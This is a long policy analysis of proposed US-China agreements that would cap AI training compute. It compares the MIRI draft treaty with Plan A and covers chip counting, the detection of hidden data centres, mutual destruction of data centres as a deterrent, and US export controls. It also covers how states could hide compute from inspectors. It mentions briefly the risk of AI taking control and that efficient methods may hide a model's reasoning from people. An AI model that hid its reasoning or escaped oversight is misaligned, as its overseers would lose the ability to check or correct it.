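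An article in War on the Rocks, a website about security policy, applies the theory to AI. It adds that some nuclear treaties rested partly on both sides' acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability. Rivals may have no such reason for restraint in a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly. Inspection also poses different risks to the United States and China. An inspector who counts chips also learns where the power lines and cooling plants are, and one who can read what the chips compute may learn how to train a better model. The United States has more training methods that an inspector could learn, while sabotage of any one large cluster would harm China more because it has fewer of them.

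Open societies resist inspection too. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, saying the system would endanger defence and business secrets without catching cheats.

### Counting chips and watching data centres

Chips are easiest to count at the factories that make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. They would not need a free press to do this, but they would need access to Chinese factories, because Huawei relies heavily on those factories.

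No international system exists yet for checking compliance with limits on AI training compute, and experience with American export controls shows that chips can go missing after a sale. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found from Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data that China has kept adapting its ways of getting restricted American chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start work at declared data centres as soon as governments let them in. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. They could also confirm that chips stayed switched off, which Koopmanschap and Barten would require whenever other checks left doubt.

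It is harder to tell what a running chip is doing without learning the company's secrets. Proposed methods include devices that record network traffic, reruns of samples of declared work, and chips that report their own location. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but would first have to build and install special hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the technology would take one to two years to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, say the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and each new data centre would cost 0.1% to 1% more.

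These are mostly estimates by people who want the technology to work, and a government trying to cheat would try to exploit every weakness in it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* therefore proposes that an independent team try to defeat the devices and publish the results, including the failures.

### Finding undeclared sites

Satellites can observe a state without its permission, and they work well on large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four smaller ones. Large sites can be recognised by their cooling equipment. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and buildings of that size rarely have large cooling towers. A site a tenth as big can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or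 supermarket, and one with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container. If a government disguises its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Satellites could help a great deal in checking compliance with a high per-run ceiling, but very little with a low one. A run of 10^26 FLOP that finishes in 29 days needs about 100,000 H100s at 40% of capacity, and at least 100 megawatts. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, could finish in the same time on 1,000 H100s, in a building that looks like a supermarket from above.

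Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres use a lot of power day and night, but so do smelters, chip factories and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. The records also belong to utilities, which in a closed state will report what the government wants. Scher and Thiergart warn that chips get about 1.6 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a site drawing 10 megawatts could hold four times as much compute after three years. They recommend tracking chips instead of looking for data centres.

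The seabed would be a difficult place to hide a large data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a hypothetical underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a serious problem. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A state would need many spare chips and connections, and satellites could observe the ships that laid the cables. Teague and colleagues think underground sites or disguised industrial buildings are more likely hiding places.

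### How many chips could stay hidden?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. As Astral Codex Ten explains, most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

Public researchers are well short of 98.5%. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Its survey of individual sites covered only large ones and accounts for 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the remaining chips but leave about a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project expects to miss 1.5%. Governments would have better records and their own spies, so 98.5% is plausible, but it is a forecast that assumes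 a lot of cooperation.

Astral Codex Ten's percentage is a share of China's own chips, while the AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects uses a share of the world's AI compute. The supplement estimates that China could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of that compute if it began a year before the agreement and the United States carried out its side competently. ChinaTalk puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. With a world total of about 20 million, 1.5% of China's compute would be 42,000 H100-equivalents, and 1.4% of the world's would be 280,000, a tenth of China's total. The smaller cluster could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a week and the larger one in about a day.

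Beijing could make the same calculation about the United States. The five largest American owners hold roughly 14 million H100-equivalents. If inspectors missed 1.5% of them, 210,000 would stay hidden, five times as many as the same error would leave hidden in China. American journalists might find some of them, but a Chinese negotiator is unlikely to rely on that.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is largely because the declared projects would have far more compute, so the result may not hold under an agreement that kept everyone's compute low.

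### Low ceilings make cheating matter more

Suppose a state hides half a unit of compute. The table compares this with its honest rival's compute under different equal ceilings on chip stocks. The last column uses Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute, and also assumes that the rival discovers the cheating and uses all its chips.

| Ceiling for each state | Hidden compute as share of ceiling | Honest rival's research speed, compared with hidden project |
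|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 14 times |
| 20 | 2.5% | 6 times |
| 5 | 10% | 3 times |
| 1 | 50% | 1.4 times |

An extra 10% of compute would barely improve a model, adding less than two weeks of recent progress by Ho and colleagues' estimate. Hidden chips are dangerous because they can do the training or research that the treaty forbids on declared ones. With a ceiling of 100, the honest state could quickly overtake a hidden project after discovering it. A ceiling of 5 would leave it much less margin, so inspectors would have to find the project sooner. That would make it harder to keep Gan's price of monitoring within what an agreement is worth.

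Cutting compute to meet a low limit also creates opportunities to cheat. If the leader has to dismantle 90 of its 100 units, a 1% error in counting those 90 would leave it with 0.9 hidden units, or 9% of its new limit.

A freeze on existing holdings protects the leader from hidden compute but not the follower. Suppose the freeze limits the leader to 100 units and the follower to 10. Half a unit hidden by the follower would equal 0.5% of the leader's stock, while half a unit hidden by the leader would equal 5% of the follower's. Under an equal ceiling of 10, half a unit hidden by either side would equal 5% of the other's stock. An American government worried mainly about Chinese cheating therefore has a reason to prefer the freeze. The risk to China from American cheating is the same under both limits. Only a higher equal ceiling would reduce it, once China had built enough chips to use the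 extra room.

### Equal ceilings with unequal inspection

Negotiators could keep the ceilings equal but require closer inspection of the closed society. Suppose, using invented figures for illustration, that employees, journalists and courts would expose a secret cluster within a year 60% of the time in the United States and 10% of the time in China. To raise the chance of exposure to 80% in both countries, inspectors working independently of these sources would need a 50% chance of finding an American cluster and a 78% chance of finding a Chinese one.

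The International Atomic Energy Agency already varies its effort in a similar way. It does fewer routine inspections in countries where, after getting wider access, it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The rules don't have to specify which governments deserve trust. China, which says each state should decide how transparent to be, would be much less likely to accept a compute treaty that singled it out for extra inspection. Such a treaty would also add to the risk that Coe and Vaynman describe, and the added risk would fall on China, which has fewer data centres to lose.

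Inspection may not need to be very unequal. If inspectors had a 70% chance of finding a secret cluster in either country, the total chance of exposure would be 88% in the United States and 73% in China. Identical rules would shrink the gap from 50 percentage points to 15. Something similar happened at Votkinsk and in Utah. Both governments had the same rights, but the Americans probably learned more because they had fewer other ways to see inside the Soviet Union.

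That reasoning works only for sites that inspectors have a good chance of finding. An American employee might report a secret cluster of 1,000 chips, while a similar cluster in China could go unnoticed by both satellites and the press. Equal inspection would therefore address much of the concern about a high ceiling, which a state can break only with a large site, but much less of the concern about a ceiling as low as 10^24 FLOP. As with Germany in the 1920s, finding a violation would also achieve little if the other government was unwilling to act on it.

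## What would the drafted agreements give each state?

Two proposals are detailed enough to show what a compute agreement would give each state. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 would halt the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades. Plan A, published in July 2026, would let development continue slowly under joint American and Chinese supervision. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A rather than predicting it, and describes a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Both proposals hold American and Chinese models to the same limit, but neither gives the two countries equal compute.

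### Four limits for every member

The MIRI draft sets four main limits, which are the same for every state that joins:

1. No developer may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
2. No developer may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an older model further.
3. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval in advance.
4. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s has to be in a monitored site.

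The second limit, 10^23 FLOP, deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty couldn't stop people from using those models, but it could stop them from improving the models much. The limit is 0.02% of the compute used to train Grok 4.

To get approval, a developer has to show inspectors all its training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and agree in writing, so either country can refuse. The developer may use only training methods on an approved list. These rules also apply outside the two countries, so an Italian university would need permission from both governments to train a mid-sized model.

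Groups of up to 16 H100s are exempt from monitoring because they are slow. Even using 8-bit arithmetic at half capacity, a group of 16 would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

### What the same numbers would cost three states

Italy has no frontier developer, but it has a large public supercomputer, Leonardo. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 13,824 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in Leonardo, which are about as powerful as 4,400 H100s. The table compares Italy with the United States and China, using the chips of the five largest American owners for the United States and ChinaTalk's estimate for China.

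| | United States | China | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips to be monitored, in H100-equivalents | 14 million | 2.8 million | 4,400 in Leonardo |
| Large recent model, compared with the 10^24 limit | Grok 4, 500 times | Qwen3-Max, 15 times | None |
| Time those chips would need to reach 10^24 FLOP | 3 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 week |

The last row assumes that the chips run at 40% of capacity and ignores the difficulty of linking millions of them.

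The United States would give up the most. The Carnegie Endowment expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or 2% of national output. In testimony to a congressional committee in April, Chan compared similar American spending plans for one year with Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion over three years. The companies could still make money by running existing models, and the draft allows exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. But companies are making much of this investment because they expect better models, and Scher and colleagues accept that industry and financial markets would suffer.

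China would give up smaller training runs than the United States would, and put fewer chips under foreign inspection. It would also give up its chance to take the lead, in return for assurance that the United States wouldn't reach superintelligence first.

Italy has no frontier model, but the draft would still restrict its researchers. The country's Leonardo supercomputer could reach 10^22 FLOP in just over an hour and a half, so anyone training a serious model on it would need foreign approval. Much smaller public machines would also be monitored. Singapore's ASPIRE 2A, for example, has 352 A100s, about seven times the computing power the draft allows outside monitored sites.

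### Why a low ceiling makes the lead matter less

Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, extra chips soon stop helping a state train better models. The United States and China each have thousands of times as many chips as they would need to finish the largest legal run in a month. A state could still use spare chips to try more ideas, but the MIRI draft largely prevents this, because each sizeable run needs the rival's approval and has to use listed methods. The draft also restricts research into better methods.

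New general-purpose models would be worse than the best existing ones, at least at first. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, cutting a training run from GPT-5's 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to 10^24 would lower capability by about 0.7 units, more than the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Each country would therefore keep using the models it had when the treaty began. America would keep its lead of four to nine months, but only in ageing models. Neither country would get closer to the superintelligence that makes a lead of a few months seem decisive.

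The United States would keep some of its advantage. With at least five times as many chips, it could run many more copies of its models, and those models would be better. Methods could also become decisive again if the research restrictions failed.

The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also suggest setting up an internationally monitored AI project first. Without one, ending the treaty would restart the race, and the state with more chips would again have the advantage.

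### Who could make more chips

The draft's equal rules would preserve a very unequal chip industry. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, which would presumably require the United States to relax its export controls on China. But sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both countries, so the United States could keep China from buying the machines it most wants.

The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. The restriction applies to both Nvidia and Huawei, but Huawei is the company trying to catch up. A technical body would have to decide whether Chinese engineers could work on a process that Taiwanese factories already use, and the American government could veto its decision. The two governments could also limit the world's annual production of AI chips.

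These clauses matter less while both countries are running old models, but they would matter a great deal if the treaty collapsed, because the United States could replace or add chips much faster than China. Under the MIRI draft, China would accept equal training limits together with a lasting disadvantage in chipmaking, the industry that decides who wins a renewed race.

### Two vetoes, and everyone else

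The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, and at first they would be its only members. Both would have to agree to any major decision. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could act alone to change the FLOP limits, but only for 30 days.

Other members could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore these and adopt its own without consulting them. In exchange, these states could keep using AI chips under monitoring and might get help with their security. A state that refused to join would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. It might still rent monitored chips in member states, although Scher and colleagues say members could block that too.

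The ban would apply even to states that didn't join. If a state tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. Other members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues think the ban must cover non-members because an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

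The draft allows force against members as well, including the United States and China, but the threat is much weaker against these two because both have nuclear weapons. The draft's rules would also protect them better. A member that suspected cheating could request an inspection, and the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call. But the Council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites, which Italy, for example, could not do. Both powers would keep their own intelligence agencies and receive all the technical body's data, but their ability to block inspections is still a serious gap in a treaty between rivals who expect each other to cheat.

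Taiwan and the Netherlands would have bargaining power because of their place in the chip supply chain, and the draft lets the Council add members with such leverage. Taiwan's membership would be awkward because Beijing claims the island as part of China, so Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept the rules and inspections without joining. Taiwan already does this with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

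### What a state would lose by leaving

A member could leave on 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable every monitored group of chips, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues say this goes further than the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties.

The exit rule is the same for every state, but the United States would have far more to surrender. It's also hard to see why a government that left to build superintelligence would destroy its chips first. If it kept them, its rival would have to attack a nuclear power or join the race. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and factories at the start instead, so that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they are optimistic about monitoring and because people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

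They also mention two ways to make leaving an agreement harder, and Plan A relies on versions of both. Each government could hold a switch that would permanently disable the other's chips, or both could put important data centres in third countries, where someone could seize or destroy them.

### Plan A's common ceiling and shifting shares

Under Plan A, companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would keep training models in monitored data centres. Both governments would set one limit on how capable the models could be and raise it together. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the plan, says the governments would pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans, then spend years using those models to work on alignment and other problems.

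Companies could look for better algorithms but would have to publish any they found, so China would get American methods without having to copy them through distillation. An international group called the Consortium would decide which algorithms were too dangerous to use.

The plan would narrow the gap in compute but not close it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports that in 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and other countries 45%. Each country would also keep some chips in reserve, in amounts that match what it had before the deal, when the United States had 80%, China 8% and other countries 12%.

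Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The table sets the world's compute before the deal at 100 units and applies those rates and shares.

| | Before the deal | 2040 | Reserves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 | 350,000 | 80 |
| China | 8 | 200,000 | 8 |
| Other countries | 12 | 450,000 | 12 |
| US to China | 10:1 | 1.75:1 | 10:1 |

China's compute could come much closer to that of the United States without any American company scrapping chips. American compute would grow more than 4,000-fold and Chinese compute 25,000-fold.

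Plan A would also limit differences in economic growth. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the size of the American economy relative to China's would have increased ninefold, enough to threaten China even if both countries had equally capable models. The governments would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all of them could monitor.

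Other countries would be what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. By 2040 they would together have more compute than either the United States or China, but no real vote on how anyone could use it. The MIRI draft would give them even less say and none of this growth.

### The threat to destroy data centres

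A government that broke the deal in 2040 could start a race with thousands of times more compute than it had before. To prevent this, Plan A would put each country's new data centres where its rival could destroy them. The United States would build nearly all its centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the rival government to keep running.

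If China found that the United States had cheated, it would cut off the American chips and destroy the data centres in Mongolia. The United States would do the same to China's chips and data centres if it found that China had cheated. The plan calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The reserve chips would survive, so each country should end up with roughly the compute it had before the deal.

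The reserves make this threat uneven. The United States has 1.75 times as much compute as China while the data centres are running, and would have ten times as much after both sides carried out the threat. By Gan's square-root rule, American research would go from 1.3 times as fast as China's to 3.2 times as fast.

Forethought points out that if the United States cheats, China would weaken its own position in the race by carrying out the threat, because its share of the remaining compute would fall. If China cheats, the United States can restore its old advantage by carrying out the same threat. The threat should therefore deter China more than it deters the United States. Equal reserves would remove this imbalance, but the United States would then lose its original lead whenever the deal failed.

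The plan would also have to include threats to other countries' data centres, because if the United States and China destroyed only each other's, everyone else would own over 99.9% of the compute that was left. In Forethought's example, Europe reaches the frontier and builds some data centres within America's reach and others within China's. The United States could then no longer stop Europe alone and would have to trust China to help. China and Europe could also cheat together.

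### Compute that builds up during a pause

The plan is meant to prevent a sudden, self-feeding acceleration of AI research, but the growing stock of chips would make that acceleration much faster if the deal failed. Forethought compares the chips to dry tinder. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes the process about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase by 2033 would therefore make it 25 times as fast, and further growth by 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast. An acceleration that would have taken a year before the deal could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

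Publishing algorithms adds to the danger because every government would know the methods the Consortium had banned, so a state that cheated could start using all of them at once.

How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. Forethought says that if uncontrolled AI is 99% likely to cause extinction, a faster acceleration can hardly make things worse. But if the risk is 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented any sudden acceleration, Plan A could create a new danger.

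The AI Futures Project relies on the threat of destruction to deter cheating, but Forethought doubts that this would work. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, and by then the cheating state could have copied its best models elsewhere, disabled the shutdown controls and sent troops to defend its data centres. Even a government that could destroy the data centres might decide not to. To prevent the other state from quickly rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of both economies.

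The logic of nuclear deterrence doesn't apply well to this choice, because under Plan A the fear of retaliation would discourage the wronged state from punishing the one that cheated. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of two economies.

Forethought would rather stop adding chips at first and let software improve slowly. It accepts that Plan A has a substantial advantage here, because large models can reason in text that people can read, while more efficient methods may hide the reasoning. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed something similar, with tight limits on the supply of compute and slower progress in algorithms, and thought it might gain 15 to 30 years. Someone replied that this was one of about five plans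 that could compete with Plan A.

A freeze on chips would make the deal's failure less dangerous, and in Gan's model it would also stop the response window from shrinking. But it would keep the ratio near 10:1, so China would lose most of the catching up that Plan A offers, and other countries would lose their large gains.

The same discussion covered whether to keep new algorithms secret. One commenter wanted criminal penalties for sharing dangerous research, with China and the United States each placing officials in the other's laboratories. Another answered that both governments would still learn of any very efficient algorithm and could each run it secretly. The AI Futures Project replied that secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though it was open to tighter controls if governments would support them.

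### China's position after a failed deal

Forethought's other main objection is that Plan A helps China. If the deal failed in 2040 and neither side destroyed the other's data centres, China would start the new race with the same algorithms and more than half as much compute as the United States. China's manufacturing strength might then put it ahead. Forethought fears that a decisive Chinese victory would produce a single global dictator.

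If both sides did destroy the data centres, China would return to its old disadvantage in chips, since the reserves can restore the old ratio of compute. The old gap in knowledge would not return, because China would still know everything that American companies had published and would probably have caught up in chip technology.

Forethought calls this objection far from decisive. It thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI taking control by much more than it increases the chance of Chinese dominance, but it gives no figures for either. An American government that cared mainly about China could weigh the two risks differently.

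### Who settles a disagreement?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on LessWrong, criticizes Plan A for explaining how governments could punish each other but not how they would make decisions together. It quotes an example from the plan in which a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president and Xi Jinping shout, bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries. More generally, governments would ban whatever most nations considered unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

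The essay argues that countries sign agreements partly to avoid settling every dispute by force. Few governments would put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two sides would resolve an ordinary disagreement. Letting other countries vote on disputes might not help, because China would probably refuse any system in which democracies could outvote it.

The AI Futures Project replied under the essay that it had deliberately chosen a loose structure and would accept a better one. It said open research and the threat of destruction would be better than the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose.

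The critic answered that a government might use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on chips than America's, Beijing might gain by destroying both countries' data centres. An unstable president might do it without any good reason. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but there may be no equally clear sign that a rival has started a dangerous acceleration, and experts may disagree about whether it has.

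The complaint about procedure is right, and the MIRI draft offers a partial remedy. The draft keeps existing limits in place until both governments agree to change them, and it bars large training runs from using a method until that method is on the approved list. Plan A could adopt the same default, which would keep the new learning method from 2031 banned until both sides accepted it and leave the capability ceiling unchanged.

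That default would favour the more cautious government, which could also demand concessions before agreeing to raise the ceiling. Compute would keep growing during a deadlock unless the governments had separately agreed to limit it.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Training limits for all members; American and Chinese vetoes | Capability ceiling; access to published algorithms; American and Chinese power to destroy each other's data centres |
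| Unequal | Chip stocks, existing models and chip industries; other members have no veto | Compute, at 35% US, 20% China and 45% others by 2040; other countries have no real vote |
| After collapse | A state that leaves must surrender its chips. If it refuses, the old inequalities in chips and models remain. | If both sides carry out the threat, the US has ten times China's compute but no lead in published methods. If neither does, the ratio is 1.75:1 and the race is much faster. |

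## What terms could Washington and Beijing both accept?

Each government will compare any treaty with what it expects to have without one. China already faces a kind of asymmetric cap, because since 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips Chinese companies may buy, while American companies can buy as many as they can afford.

### The limits Washington already imposes

Until 2022, American officials mostly tried to keep one or two generations ahead of China in important technologies, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan. The Biden administration decided this was no longer enough, and its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the aim was now to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in fields such as advanced chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the best AI chips and the machines for making them, and it intended to refuse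 most applications. A year later it tightened the technical test and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop resale, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains.

In January 2025 the administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which put every country in one of three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Each remaining country, including Poland, Switzerland and India, could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with larger allowances for approved companies. The rule also restricted exports of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

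This rule was probably the closest any government has come to writing national compute caps into law. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, partly because it thought the tiers would offend dozens of friendly countries. The formal repeal came in November 2026, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

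In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set the terms in a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received for use at home. An American laboratory has to test samples, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The US government also collects a 25% tariff as the chips pass through the country.

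The 50% limit covers one type of chip, and American companies can also buy newer ones, so it would not produce a 2:1 ratio in total compute. But Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that it could allow sales of 2 million H200s. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, compared that to all the compute a typical American frontier company owned at the time, according to The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. Two million H200s would add about 70% to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's stock. If American compute did not grow, a 10:1 American advantage would fall to about 6:1.

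Beijing has limited the sales more than Washington has. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s did not reach ByteDance and Tencent until August, and that Beijing made both companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. The chips in Hong Kong would increase China's estimated compute by about a fifth. Beijing was forgoing that compute, apparently to give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a market.

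### Closing the rental route

Chinese companies could rent chips that export rules stopped them from buying. A 2023 rule banned exports "for an entity" based in China but didn't make clear whether this covered a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centres over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of this was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

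On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies based in China or other restricted countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of capacity, 750 H100s would take 39 days to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP and more than a year to complete one of 10^25. The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, so a company might still rent chips at several separate sites, but it would struggle to combine them for one large run.

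According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips a data centre installed years ago if the operator starts using them for Chinese customers. Operators that already have such customers get 90 days to obtain a licence.

The investment bank Jefferies thought the rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in its last quarter, or about $10 billion a year at that rate. Some of the revenue in Jefferies' forecast would come from non-Chinese customers, but the comparison suggests that China had come to get much more compute from renting than from legal imports.

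### How far the controls have slowed China

American export controls have had a clearer effect on China's supply of AI chips than on its models. America's share of the world's new AI compute has risen since 2022, though heavy spending by American companies explains some of that. Chinese models have stayed only months behind American ones, but they might have caught up without the controls.

Smuggling and renting weakened the controls, as did the chips Chinese companies had bought before the rules tightened. Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek trained its 2025 models partly on those earlier purchases. The November rule is too recent to have affected any model Chinese companies have released.

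### Managing the ratio from Washington

Phillips-Robins and Tan accept that the Trump administration wants to sell chips and ask how it could do so without losing America's lead. They would let China buy American chips no better than the best its own factories make in commercial quantities. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei, but Chinese companies wouldn't automatically benefit whenever American chips improved. Washington would also limit the number sold, to keep American compute at about 8 or 9 times China's.

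John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, proposed a stricter version. Sales would stop whenever the ratio fell below 10:1 and resume when it rose above that.

Moving from 10:1 to 8:1 would let China's stock grow by 25% if America's stayed the same. On ChinaTalk's estimate, that is another 700,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of what the H200 rule could allow. But American compute is growing quickly, and under a fixed ratio China's allowance would grow just as fast. If American compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, the rate at which world compute has been growing, China could go from 2.8 million to 7.3 million H100-equivalents with no change in the ratio.

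The uncertainty about China's stock is larger than the difference between these targets. ChinaTalk's plausible range is 1.9 million to 5.6 million. If the true figure is at the top, a ratio that American officials believe to be 10:1 is really 5:1. Moolenaar proposes that the intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that these agencies are not set up for commercial analysis, and that one bad estimate could lead officials to approve a year's worth of chips, which would then run for several years. They suggest that officials decide in advance whether selling too many chips or too few would be the worse mistake.

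Export licences also can't fully enforce a ratio, because Washington can stop Nvidia from selling to China but can't stop Huawei from producing chips. If Chinese factories improved enough, China could pass the limit without importing anything. Only an agreement that covered domestic production could prevent that, and China would want something in return.

### What each government says it wants

The US government is open about wanting to stay ahead. The H200 rule cites "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" and states that its conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. When the Commerce Department announced the rental rule, it described the United States as the global leader in advanced computing, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump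 said that China wanted to halt American progress because it was far behind, and that he intended to keep the lead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that every country should have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. Including social systems rules out limits based on whether a state is a democracy. The initiative also opposes blocs and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology.

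Xi has made the same points himself. In 2024 he told President Biden that a major country should not pursue "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a few technologies (KIOS, *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*, 2024). In 2025 he proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and called AI a "public good for the international community" (Newsmax, *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade*, 2025). The United States has refused to let international bodies regulate AI. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation and warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" (Tian, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*, 2026).

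China could sign an equal ceiling on training compute without contradicting its principle of an equal right to develop AI, even if it had far fewer chips than the ceiling allowed. A treaty that set a 10:1 ratio would be much harder to reconcile with that principle. Beijing has also been willing to accept unequal outcomes when it chose them, as it did by leaving H200 chips in Hong Kong.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

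During the May visit the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, when Xi came to Washington, they set up that dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", and says the leaders agreed on the term. The Chinese State Council's version, in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI". Neither text includes a limit on compute, chips or models.

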